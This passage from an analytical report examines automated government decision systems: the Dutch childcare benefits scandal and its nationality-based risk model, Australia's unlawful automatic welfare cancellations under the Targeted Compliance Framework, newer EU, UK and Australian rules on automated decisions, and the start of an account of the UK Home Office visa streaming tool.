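The tax authority trained its risk classification model on past applications. The model used several dozen indicators, each with its own weight. An application gained points for every indicator it met, and the total was its risk score. The model was self-learning, meaning it adjusted to new cases without a programmer changing it.

The system automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official, who could see the application but not the reasons for its score. The official could check the parent's papers for mistakes but could not tell whether the score reflected a suspicious pattern or the parent's foreign nationality. According to Amnesty, payments also stopped as soon as an application was selected, so a parent could lose money before anyone had found an error.

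The citizenship indicator took the form "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this argument, because the model still separated Dutch citizens from everyone else, even though it did not distinguish between, for example, Ghanaians and Germans. An agency may need to know an applicant's nationality to establish whether she is entitled to a benefit, which is different from treating nationality as a sign that her application is wrong. The Data Protection Authority found discrimination over at least the period from March 2016 to October 2018. Later statistical audits tried to measure how much the indicator changed anyone's chance of selection, which cannot be determined from the design alone.

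Officials also searched by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Removing the citizenship indicator from the model would not have stopped any of this. Amnesty concluded that the tax authority had engaged in racial profiling and asked the government to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in scoring people for fraud. Amnesty did not claim that the model had caused all the harm.

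### Whole groups under suspicion

The parents in the best-known cases came under scrutiny because of the childminding centre they used. In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. The case did not involve childcare, but it intensified a campaign against benefit fraud. The tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to find the intermediaries who organised such schemes.

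In practice officials pursued the intermediaries' customers. When the team suspected a childcare organisation, the authority could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning, and then search each family's papers for mistakes. No figures supported the assumption that 80% of such a group were in the wrong. In 2015 senior officials noted that politicians should be told about the "dilemma" of the other 20%. The House of Representatives inquiry found that this item stayed on an action list for a long time and then disappeared, with no record of the outcome.

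Strict checks could easily seem to confirm the assumption. A project proposal from the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, stated that the contracts or timesheets of most childminding centres contained inaccuracies. An official who looked hard enough would therefore find something wrong with most families' records, whether or not anyone had cheated.

The authority also had a financial reason to keep looking. It received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the money every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits, and its managers worked on this basis until 2019. As with Robodebt, the government had already counted on the savings and stood to lose money by admitting that many of the suspects were innocent.

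### From a missing €400 to a debt of €12,000

Suppose a parent's childcare cost €15,000 in a year. The state covered 80%, so she received €12,000 and had to pay €3,000 herself. Two years later she can document only €2,600 of her own contribution. On a proportionate reading of the law, she has proved costs of €14,600 and was entitled to 80% of that, or €11,680, so she owes €320.

Under the all-or-nothing rule she owes €12,000, even though the money went to the childminder and the child received the care. If the authority finds the same gap in each of the five previous years, her debt rises to €72,000, compared with €1,920 under the proportionate reading.

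The figures in this example are invented, but real cases were at least as harsh. In one that reached court in 2019, a parent had childcare costs of €11,891 and could prove payment of €11,775.56. The authority set the allowance at zero because the parent could not prove payment of the remaining €115.44, less than 1% of the cost. The same missing receipt also produced a much larger debt for a poor family than for a rich one, because the state paid up to 96% of the costs of parents on low incomes but only a third for those on high incomes.

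The rule came from a choice the tax authority made in 2009, before it had the computer system that selected suspect applications. It had asked the State Advocate, the government's legal adviser, what to do about parents who had not paid their own contribution. He recommended a lower allowance and an individual assessment, though he thought the strict reading "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraud. It looked to the courts to confirm the decision, without putting it to politicians, and later applied the rule to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

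Parliament could have included a hardship clause when it passed the benefits law in 2005. The Council of State, which advises the government, had recommended one so that officials could depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the authority to apply the rules mechanically and exceptions would disrupt that. The system's harshest automatic feature was thus a rule that people had chosen to write into law, and officials could apply it with a calculator.

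### The label of gross negligence

Most people who owed money to the tax authority could ask for a personal repayment plan. The authority set monthly payments according to their means and stopped collecting them after two years, although for another three years it could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax rebates. Parents whom it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence had no right to such a plan and had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. That meant €500 a month on a debt of €12,000, or €3,000 a month on €72,000. If they missed payments, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their house. The label could also exclude them from debt counselling.

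The authority refused about two-thirds of requests for personal plans on this ground, in many cases without a second official looking at the decision. A common reason was that a parent had been late to report that the childcare had stopped. A memo from February 2016 proposed clearing 7,000 outstanding requests faster by giving the label by default, without any check, to anyone who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare allowance. Amnesty International describes this as the authority's actual practice, but the 2020 inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal.

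Under a threshold of this kind, a large debt produced by one harsh rule would have become grounds for applying another. The parent in the example would owe €320 on a proportionate reading, far below the threshold. The all-or-nothing rule raised her debt to €12,000, and the size of that debt would then have counted as proof of her negligence. The government later found 94% of the labels unjustified, based on a random check and the standards of 2020. Applying the label by default would help explain such a high figure.

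### Why the highest court was part of the failure

Even when parents won in a district court, the tax authority could appeal to the Council of State. The council's judicial division, which is separate from the division that had recommended the hardship clause, makes the final ruling in such cases. It sided with the authority.

Dutch administrative law forbids a decision that harms someone out of proportion to its purpose, but this rule applies only where a statute leaves officials room to weigh the interests involved. Section 26 of the benefits law stated that when the authority recovered an allowance from someone, that person owed the entire amount. The Council held that this left no room to weigh interests, so it did not consider whether the debt was disproportionate.

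The weak point in this argument is that Section 26 determines how much of a debt a parent must pay, but not how large the allowance should have been. Under the Childcare Act, the allowance depended on the parents' means and the costs of care, and no provision cancelled the whole allowance when a parent could not prove part of those costs. In a leading case of June 2016, the authority told the Council that the law did not let it take account of what a parent had demonstrably paid. It also opposed a threshold under which proof of, for example, 95% of the costs would have been enough. The Council agreed with the authority.

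Parents had another possible argument under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects people's possessions, but the Council held that an advance payment was not a possession. The Venice Commission notes that the Council had already weighed proportionality under the Convention in other disputes about income-related allowances. In 2020, a district court in The Hague also relied on the Convention when it stopped SyRI, a different Dutch system for detecting fraud. Dutch courts may not test acts of parliament against the national constitution, so once the Council had rejected the Convention argument, parents had no higher law to appeal to.

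These rulings almost obliged the authority to do what it had previously chosen to do, which was to recover the full amount. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, wanted the clients of a childminding centre called De Appelbloesem to pay only their unpaid contributions. On 19 December the Council upheld full recovery. His officials then told him he no longer had any other legal option, and he gave way. Two years later tax officials themselves proposed recovering only the unpaid contribution, and Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, supported them. Officials at Social Affairs opposed a change, and neither ministry's political leader pursued it.

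The effect on a parent was much the same in both countries, but the Dutch errors were harder to correct because officials could cite rulings in their favour from the highest court. Australian officials, by contrast, had ignored tribunal rulings that went against them.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the rulings bound the authority. Professor Marseille told the inquiry that the Council would have accepted a milder policy from the authority. Professor Zijlstra, who analysed the case law for the inquiry, thought this possible but unlikely. Professor Michiel Scheltema argued that the authority should have acted first, since it was better placed than a court to see how the rule was affecting people. The authority never tried a milder policy, so nobody can settle the question. But it had a free choice in 2009, and the legislature could have changed the law at any time.

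The lawyer González Pérez, whose practice represented many of the parents, has argued that the Council had shown some humanity in its rulings since 2013 and that the tax authority had refused to. Zijlstra replied that the few milder rulings did not alter the Council's hard line.

### What the judges knew

Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who headed the Council's judicial division, told a later inquiry that the court had long been unaware that repayment was ruining parents. According to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), he testified that the tax authority had always promised a payment arrangement but had then not considered what people could afford. His defence has some merit, because parents labelled grossly negligent could not get a payment plan suited to their means, and the Venice Commission reports that the authority seems to have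 kept general instructions out of the files it gave to the courts.

But parents had told the judges about their situation. In August 2013 the Council rejected an appeal by a woman who argued that the repayment had caused her significant financial hardship. When it finally changed its position, it wrote that the seriousness of the consequences had become clear from the many similar cases it had received over the years. The judges may not have known how widespread the problem was, but they knew what they were being asked to approve in each case.

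Few outsiders could have pointed out the pattern to the judges. The Netherlands publishes only about 5% of its court judgments. Zijlstra found that law journals had printed some of the all-or-nothing rulings without critical commentary, and that only two commentators had criticised this line of cases before October 2019. One was a tax adviser and the other was Scheltema, who did so in a lecture on 5 April 2019 attended by several of the Council's judges.

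On 24 April the Council ruled for the parent with the missing €115.44, but only because such a small gap did not prove that she had failed to pay. On 23 October it abandoned the rule itself, although the relevant wording of the law had not changed. It now read the Childcare Act as allowing the authority to base the allowance on the costs a parent had paid. This gave the authority room to weigh interests, so it had to act proportionately.

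The tax authority had defended the rule as a deterrent, arguing that parents would have nothing to lose by overstating their costs if they lost only the excess when caught. The Council accepted that deterrence mattered but not that it justified taking away the whole allowance. A fine proportionate to a deliberate overstatement would also deter parents from overstating their costs, without ruining those who had lost a receipt.

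Courts elsewhere have also deferred to welfare agencies. The Venice Commission describes a Norwegian case in which the welfare agency misapplied European law and wrongly barred people on certain benefits from travelling to other European countries. Some went to prison for fraud. Prosecutors and courts, including the Supreme Court, had largely relied on the agency's reading of the law.

### The Palmen memo and the Ombudsman

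The most detailed warning from inside the tax authority concerned CAF 11, the case of the childminding centre where investigators found no fraud. In 2014 the authority stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used the centre. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the authority had broken the rules in stopping one parent's payments. Five days later Palmen, a senior legal adviser who had spent four months on the affair, sent the management team a memo.

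Palmen wrote in a memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly. She asked how it could have stopped 300 people's benefits for an invalid reason and then ignored their objections for two years, and she advised compensation. The managers discussed the memo the next day, but only as a matter of procedure. They then invited the parents' lawyer to talks about a solution, where they asked for more documents.

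The memo was supposed to go into the records of the meeting, but nobody put it there. In June 2019 it reached the junior minister's office in a set of factsheets, but it was missing from the next version. The House of Representatives inquiry could not establish who was responsible. Parliament asked for the memo in October 2020 and received a copy without its most important passages. The ministry sent the full text on 4 December, after those passages came up in a public hearing.

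The director in charge of benefits, Gerard Blankestijn, testified that he saw nothing strange in not telling ministers about the memo, because it was only a recommendation and the Ombudsman had since raised the same points. Carelessness could explain the missing record of 2017, but not why the ministry removed the key passages three years later.

The National Ombudsman published his report on CAF 11 in August 2017. He found, among other things, that the authority had not told parents which documents were missing, so they could hardly explain why its decision was wrong. Officials in Australia had misled the Ombudsman there into a report that protected Robodebt, whereas the Dutch report was right about the case but made little difference.

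One reason was that the report dealt with a single group of 232 families. Senior officials told ministers that the authority had stopped cutting off whole groups in 2016 and that the problem was solved. Neither Wiebes nor his successor, Menno Snel, asked whether there were other such groups. Wiebes wrote on a draft apology that "we should not be too humble". In September 2017 he told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. Snel decided that parents who wanted compensation could apply for it individually.

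### Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament

After the failed talks of 2017, González Pérez took the case to Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who then questioned ministers about it for years. Parliament had already passed a motion in 2010 asking the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding organisations instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. The minister replied that the law required parents to repay and that parents could sue the organisation themselves.

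The decisive pressure came in 2019, when questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led the authority to re-examine its reasons for suspecting the CAF 11 parents. On 4 June, Snel learned that those reasons were too weak. He wanted to compensate the parents but first asked an outside committee how to do it, partly because he feared setting an expensive precedent. Meanwhile, he let the authority keep collecting debts from parents in similar cases until early November, when parliament insisted that it stop.

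The committee, led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner, concluded on 14 November that the authority had shown institutional bias against the CAF 11 parents. By Christmas, 280 of the 287 parents had received compensation. The cabinet introduced proportionate calculation for everyone on 25 December.

None of these people could overturn the rule themselves, but a lawyer could bring cases, a journalist could publish what she found, and a member of parliament could demand answers. Together they made the policy too embarrassing to defend. They may also have influenced the Council of State, which reversed its position after months of bad publicity, but Zijlstra thought it impossible to say what had changed the judges' minds.

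The Data Protection Authority published its findings on the risk score in July 2020, seven months after the all-or-nothing rule had ended. The parliamentary inquiry committee held its hearings that November. In its report of 17 December, it blamed the administration, the legislature and the courts, and concluded that parents had never had a chance. Ministers complained that a "layer of loam" between them and their officials kept bad news from reaching them. The committee accepted that officials had told ministers too little, but also found that ministers had not asked probing questions.

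The government resigned on 15 January 2021 more to take political responsibility than to correct the system, since the rule had ended more than a year before. Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised and announced reforms, stayed on as caretaker, and returned to office after the next election.

### Did the safeguards work?

Parliament asked the Venice Commission for an opinion a month after the resignation. The Commission called the failures serious and systemic and found that they involved all branches of government. But it judged that "eventually the rule of law mechanisms in the Netherlands did work", citing the Ombudsman's report, the parliamentary inquiry and the changes in the law. It added that the reaction had taken much longer than it should have and that serious damage had been done. The Council of Europe's press release, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens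 in the Netherlands* (2021), repeated the favourable judgement but left out the criticism of the delay.

The legal scholar Ingrid Leijten doubted the conclusion, pointing out in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Review in Sight?* (2021) that the victims still had no structural solution. She did welcome the Commission's attention to fundamental rights, because Dutch courts had dismissed the Convention's protection of property in a few lines. But she thought more flexible officials would not be enough to prevent another scandal if people had no substantive rights that a court would enforce.

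Emma Schulte was harsher in Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) and called the opinion evasive. The Commission had written that members of governing parties should be able to scrutinise ministers without seeming disloyal. Schulte noted that it did not mention the obvious example, a leaked document from coalition talks suggesting that Omtzigt find "a position elsewhere". She also argued that the cabinet had timed its resignation to escape parliamentary scrutiny. That goes too far, because parliament requested the opinion after the resignation and later held a second inquiry. Resigning did, however, spare ministers a vote on their conduct.

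The Commission's own evidence gives its critics considerable support. It wrote that the Ombudsman's report had not prompted rapid action by parliament or the government, yet it listed the same report among the mechanisms that worked. The safeguards did eventually stop the rule, which does not happen in many countries. But tax officials had advice against the rule in 2009 and kept it for ten years. If correction includes repaying the people harmed, it was far from complete when the Commission gave its verdict.

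### The second inquiry and the problem of compensation

The 2020 inquiry established what happened but left open how it could have happened. Parliament gave that question to a new committee with a wider remit, which covered the government's whole approach to fraud. The committee's report was the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024).

According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the committee found that several government services had registered nationality as a risk factor and that the patterns behind the scandal still existed. It blamed members of parliament for voting for bad laws, and the press for hyping the Bulgarian fraud. Journalists had thus encouraged the crackdown six years before they helped to expose the scandal in 2019. Contradicting the Council of State's defence, the committee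 also concluded that the court had kept approving the all-or-nothing rule after its disastrous consequences were known. The court had apologised to parents in 2021.

The committee wanted wider access to legal aid and a budget of €100 million for the Data Protection Authority. Both proposals would strengthen bodies outside the deciding agency, and wider legal aid would have helped parents who could not afford to fight a debt all the way to the highest court.

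DutchNews.nl also reported that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The number does not show how many removals the scandal caused, because some of these families may have had other serious problems. Money is a poor remedy for families who did lose children because of the scandal. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, who were still fighting to get their children back from foster care when the report appeared.

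In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the authority had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Parents with larger losses could get more, but the procedure was so complex that some faced waiting years, and thousands were still waiting in early 2024.

By 2026 the government also faced the complaint that it had compensated too many parents. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarised an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, based on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. *NRC* reported that the Ministry of Finance had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. At €30,000 each, that would come to €600 million.

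A flat payment was bound to lead to mistakes of this kind. It spared parents from having to prove their losses to the government that had caused them, but it gave the same €30,000 to a family that had briefly lost a small sum and to one that needed far more. Careful individual assessment would have avoided this but caused even longer delays. Poor records probably made the choice harder, since the authority had often not noted why it considered a parent negligent. The Dutch government also had to work out whom it had wronged, whereas Australia could calculate most Robodebt refunds from what people had repaid.

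## Watchdog reports and new rules since the two scandals

When the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, another Australian welfare system had been cancelling payments unlawfully for 15 months, and it continued for another year. The system enforces the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. The case is a good test of whether agencies now catch such failures sooner, because the same agency ran Robodebt and these cancellations, and the same Ombudsman's office oversaw both.

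According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules, and Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, pays and stops the benefits. Private employment agencies, known as providers, deal with most jobseekers and can give a demerit to anyone who misses a task without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of doing what the provider asks. If so, they enter the "Penalty Zone", where a first failure costs a week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, so the person gets nothing for four weeks and then has to reapply.

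### One changed word

Until April 2022, officials had to impose the penalty on a jobseeker in the Penalty Zone who kept failing to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on 8 April changed "must" to "may" in the law, and officials who rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. The memorandum accompanying the bill gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Even if oversleeping is a poor excuse, four weeks without income is a heavy penalty for arriving a few hours late.

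Nobody changed the software, so the system still cancelled a payment automatically once a Services Australia officer had spoken to the jobseeker, rejected their excuse and recorded the failure. The officer never considered whether the payment should be cancelled. The system cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people, before DEWR paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the officers investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone over this period and rejected 27% of them after talking to the jobseeker. Humans therefore took part in these decisions and often disagreed with the providers, but they considered only the one question that the old law required them to answer.

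### Why the checks missed it

DEWR thought the amendment would bring the law into line with what officials already did, so it saw no need to change anything. Its policy staff assumed the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automated, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions", although the decisions it covered were already automated.

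Services Australia came close to spotting the problem a year before it arose. In April 2021 its staff read a draft of the bill, asked what removing "must" would do and said a meeting about it was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that existing processes would stay the same and that it understood the change would not affect Services Australia. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and a month later the government introduced the bill.

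The routine checks could not have made up for this. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, which still provided for automatic cancellation. Services Australia's quality check looked for decisions without a legal basis, but its staff assumed that automatic cancellations had one. To find the fault, somebody had to trace the wording of the statute through to the code, as the Ombudsman's own guidance on automated decisions recommends.

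Jobseekers could not readily find it either. The template cancellation letter stated that the person had no reasonable excuse, gave no further reasons, and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. Recipients could dispute the finding about their excuse, but only someone who knew social security law would realise that the officer had skipped a step. DEWR also learned little from complaints. Jobseekers made 11,652 complaints about employment services in the two years to July 2024, but the department could not tell the Commonwealth Ombudsman what the outcomes were or how many provider decisions people had challenged.

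Outside lawyers came across the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. By then the cancellations had been unlawful for 17 months, and they might have continued for much longer if the lawyers had not been doing that work.

DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on whether the cancellations were lawful. It received a draft in March 2024, paused the cancellations in July and got the final version in September. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it unclear whether the department should have stopped as soon as it heard of the risk, but was sure that the March draft gave it enough to act on. By waiting, DEWR left jobseekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. It still paused them within about four months of receiving the draft, whereas Robodebt ran for 15 months after a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible.

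The department paused the penalties without announcing it publicly. It briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024 and put a short note in its quarterly statistics the next day. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending jobseekers letters threatening a cancellation it could no longer impose.

### Was it sooner?

The unlawful cancellations lasted 27 months, compared with more than four years for Robodebt and ten years for the Dutch all-or-nothing rule. But the same system had other faults, some of which lasted longer. A jobseeker whose payment is suspended has 28 days to meet the condition for restoring it, which DEWR calls a reconnection requirement. The software counted the 28 days from the wrong notice and cancelled payments about two days early. This fault began in December 2020, and DEWR identified it in September 2024.

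Two other errors, both ordinary software faults, kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long and affected 1,165 jobseekers in total. The department's IT staff found one of them in April 2020, but DEWR did not release a fix until 2023, and the repairs caused a further error that wrongly penalised 73 people. The discretion error, by contrast, came to light fairly quickly, through luck.

The Ombudsman did a better job than in 2017, when the office accepted a departmental secretary's assurance that Robodebt complied with the law. This time the office concluded for itself that both agencies had acted "contrary to law". Its task was easier, though, because DEWR had already admitted the problem and stopped. The investigation documented what had happened and how, but the Ombudsman had neither discovered the error nor ended it.

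### Repaying people for a decision nobody made

DEWR began contacting the 964 people in June 2025. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445.

These figures also show how much the missing question mattered. The department had believed the amendment would not change practice, but its own reviewers decided that in about two-thirds of cases the person would have kept their payment if the decision had been lawful.

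DEWR's test has some logic, because the government's compensation scheme covers losses caused by bad administration, and a person whom an official would have penalised anyway arguably lost nothing through the error. But reviewers had to guess from the file how a conversation would have gone several years earlier, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers' notes on jobseekers were often minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia decided that 51% of the people whose capability it assessed could not meet their requirements. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed. If the most important facts often emerge only in conversation, a review of the files will miss some people who deserved to keep their money.

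The Ombudsman called the approach unfair, mainly because it left the people harmed by an official error to do the work of correcting it. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when or why it had cancelled their payment. They could add information only after DEWR had found too little evidence of a loss, and anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. As under Robodebt, though in a milder form, the burden of proof fell on the people affected.

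Of those affected, 46% were First Nations people, who made up 16% of the jobseekers using providers. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or mental illness. The software fault applied to everybody who reached the third penalty, so the disparity must have arisen earlier, in who received demerits and whose excuses officials accepted. Those earlier decisions were often wrong. In its own reviews, DEWR removed almost one in five of the failures that providers had recorded.

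A second and much larger round of compensation began in October 2026. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers people whose payments the system cancelled too early because they had failed to reconnect. It also covers people who lost payments for refusing or leaving a job after April 2022, where officials may again have failed to use their discretion. DEWR invites those it thinks most likely to qualify. A written statement is usually enough to claim the lost benefit, but further losses above A$250 require evidence. This process is closer to what the Ombudsman wanted because people can describe their losses before the department decides, although they still have to apply.

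Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres specialising in welfare law, estimates that the government illegally cancelled the payments of roughly 310,000 people. Fewer will have lost money they needed, because some had found work and would have stopped claiming anyway, and others would also have missed the correct deadline. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives such cases as its reason for a targeted scheme. But the estimate suggests that the 964 people in the Ombudsman's reports were a small part of the problem.

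### The penalties return

In December 2025 the government announced A$44 million to repair the system. The Point (2026), a news site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank, reported that most of the money would pay for human decision-makers. DEWR promised that penalties would stay paused until it could clearly show that its process complied with the law.

Two of the paused powers were restored on 26 October 2026, so DEWR can again cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect within four weeks and suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. The power behind the 985 unlawful cancellations was not restored. In August, the department's secretary, Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that this power would remain paused until the department had put safeguards in place, probably until early 2027.

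Duggan argued that the penalties should resume because parliament had enacted them and the department had a duty to administer them, as long as it did so lawfully. He made the October date conditional on successful software tests and better guidance for decision-makers. DEWR and Services Australia had also agreed a protocol setting out what each of them checks when the law changes, which directly addresses the confusion of 2021.

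Five organisations on DEWR's own reference group for the framework objected in a joint statement, published by the Antipoverty Centre (2026) in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. They argued that the department had not shown how its new processes dealt with the problems the Ombudsman had found, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on its helpline to contest a penalty. In a single year before the pause, officials cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the rules that were about to return.

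The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, added that a payment could again be cancelled without human oversight. In December DEWR had written that somebody would consider a jobseeker's circumstances before any decision to cancel a payment for missed obligations. In the same statement, however, it promised to remove automation only "where required by law". On DEWR's description of the reconnection rule, a person who misses the four-week deadline loses the payment, so there seems to be nothing for an official to consider. Automatic cancellation may therefore be lawful here, but many readers of the December statement would have expected a person to review these cases too.

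The critics oppose compulsory activities for welfare recipients altogether, so some of their objections would apply even to a system that worked perfectly. Their complaint about proof is stronger. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte, which had reviewed the software for DEWR, could give no assurance about the integrity of the decisions it produced. The secretary of the department that had made the errors then had to decide when the repairs were good enough. The Ombudsman had recommended keeping the cancellations paused until the secretary was satisfied that they complied with the law, but could not veto the secretary's decision. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the department pointed to IT changes, guidance and training, which someone outside the department should ideally test.

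### When a reviewer can only order another assessment

DEWR could correct its cancellations by having an official use the discretion the law provided. But reportedly no official can override the results of two newer Australian systems, which calculate how much support the government will fund for older people and for people with disabilities. A reviewer who thinks a result is wrong can reportedly order a new assessment but cannot substitute a different amount.

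The law on disability support is at least consistent with these reports. Under amendments parliament passed in 2024, a participant's budget is calculated from an assessment of their needs, using a method the minister sets in a legal instrument. A tribunal must follow that instrument unless the instrument is invalid, so it can more easily question what the assessor recorded than how the method converts that into money. In aged care, people can ask for a review of the decision on their funding level, but that right is less useful if the reviewer has to accept the tool's result.

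The government has defended standardised assessment in the disability scheme as fairer and more consistent. This is a serious argument, because planners using their own judgement can give two people with the same needs very different budgets, and applicants who argue their case best tend to get more.

A new assessment helps when the facts were wrong. If an assessor recorded that a woman can climb stairs when she can't, the second result should be better. But if the formula gives too little weight to, for example, a condition that is severe on some days and mild on others, each new assessment will repeat the mistake. Australian tribunal members who disagreed with income averaging could at least cancel the debt in front of them. A reviewer without that power can only send the person back to be assessed with the same formula, which a minister, parliament or a court would have to change.

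### What the new rules would change

The Australian parliament anticipated some of these dangers. The Act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework for employment services, covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. More than four years later, the framework was still a draft. DEWR consulted the public on it in September 2026 and was considering the responses when the penalties resumed.

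Robodebt was part of the reason the secretary delayed the framework. The Royal Commission had recommended reforming automated decision-making, and the secretary wanted the framework to match rules for the whole government. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued the framework and revised it later.

Those wider rules do not exist yet either. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has proposed legislation for a framework that would bind every department and require enough transparency for people to understand the decisions made about them. Such a law would probably need the government's support to pass.

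The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. The requirements for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027. Under the Act as originally adopted, high-risk systems that public authorities were already using had until August 2030 to comply.

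The United Kingdom has moved towards permitting more automation. Its earlier law, like the EU's, restricted significant decisions made without human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts much of that restriction and relies instead on safeguards for the individual, but it keeps the restriction for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

The European and British rules both help people notice that software has affected them. The AI Act requires an authority to tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and the British Act requires that people receive information about significant automated decisions. The Dutch parents had neither of these protections. The Australian draft could similarly help jobseekers, but only in employment services.

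Of the new rules, the AI Act does the most to help prove what a system did. Developers have to examine their training data for bias, authorities have to keep logs, and a person harmed by a decision can ask what role the system played in it. These duties would have made it much easier to show that the Dutch risk model used citizenship. But the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only applies rules written by people, even though a wrong formula can do as much damage as a biased model. The Act would therefore probably have done nothing about Robodebt or the jobseeker cancellations.

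The British safeguards depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". If it did, the rights to be told about the decision and to demand human intervention do not apply. The Australian officers who interviewed jobseekers rejected more than a quarter of the alleged failures. A British agency with the same process could argue that its decisions were not automated, even though nobody had made the judgement the law required. A later section covers experiments on human reviewers, which bear on how much such involvement achieves in practice.

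The AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it. Regulators outside the agency can also order that a system be withdrawn if it breaks the rules. The British Act lets a person contest a decision, but the formula may stay in place for everyone else. The Australian framework would come from the secretary of the department that runs the system, so it would do little to check the department's power unless a court or parliament enforced it.

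None of these rules gives everyone harmed by a faulty system an automatic right to repayment. For example, an Australian jobseeker whose payment was cancelled by the software two days early in 2021 still has to fill in a form to seek repayment.

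## Court files and official records on immigration and citizenship screening

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used software called the streaming tool to rate visa applicants by risk. Someone applying from abroad could be refused without ever learning that the software had rated her a high risk, whereas an Australian jobseeker whose payment stops knows at once that something has happened. Most of what outsiders know about the tool comes from two inspections and from what the Home Office disclosed when a charity sued.

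### How the streaming tool sorted applications

Bolt (2017), then the official inspector of Britain's border and immigration services, gives the fullest description of the Home Office's visa screening tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*. The tool was a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ended in a rating of green for low risk, amber for medium risk or red for a greater likelihood of refusal. An official then granted or refused the visa. The Home Office regularly updated the tool with data on known abuses, such as visitors who had broken the conditions of their visas.

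The rating affected how much time an officer had to decide an application. Managers in Croydon, one of the main processing centres, expected an officer to decide 75 green visitor applications in a day, or 25 red ones. In a working day of seven and a half hours, that is six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Officers put amber and red applications through further checks, such as phoning the applicant's employer.

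It was also easier for officers to agree with the rating than to go against it. Managers routinely checked only decisions that went against the rating, and according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), an officer who wanted to approve a red application had to justify this to someone more senior.

In January and February 2017, officers in Croydon refused 3.6% of visitor applications rated green, 18.9% of those rated amber and 51.4% of those rated red. These figures do not prove that the ratings influenced officers, because an accurate tool would produce a similar pattern even if officers never saw its ratings. However, officers granted 72% of red-rated applications to settle in the UK, but only 62.5% of amber-rated ones. The tool seems to have been a poor guide in those cases, and officers seem to have felt free to depart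 from its ratings.

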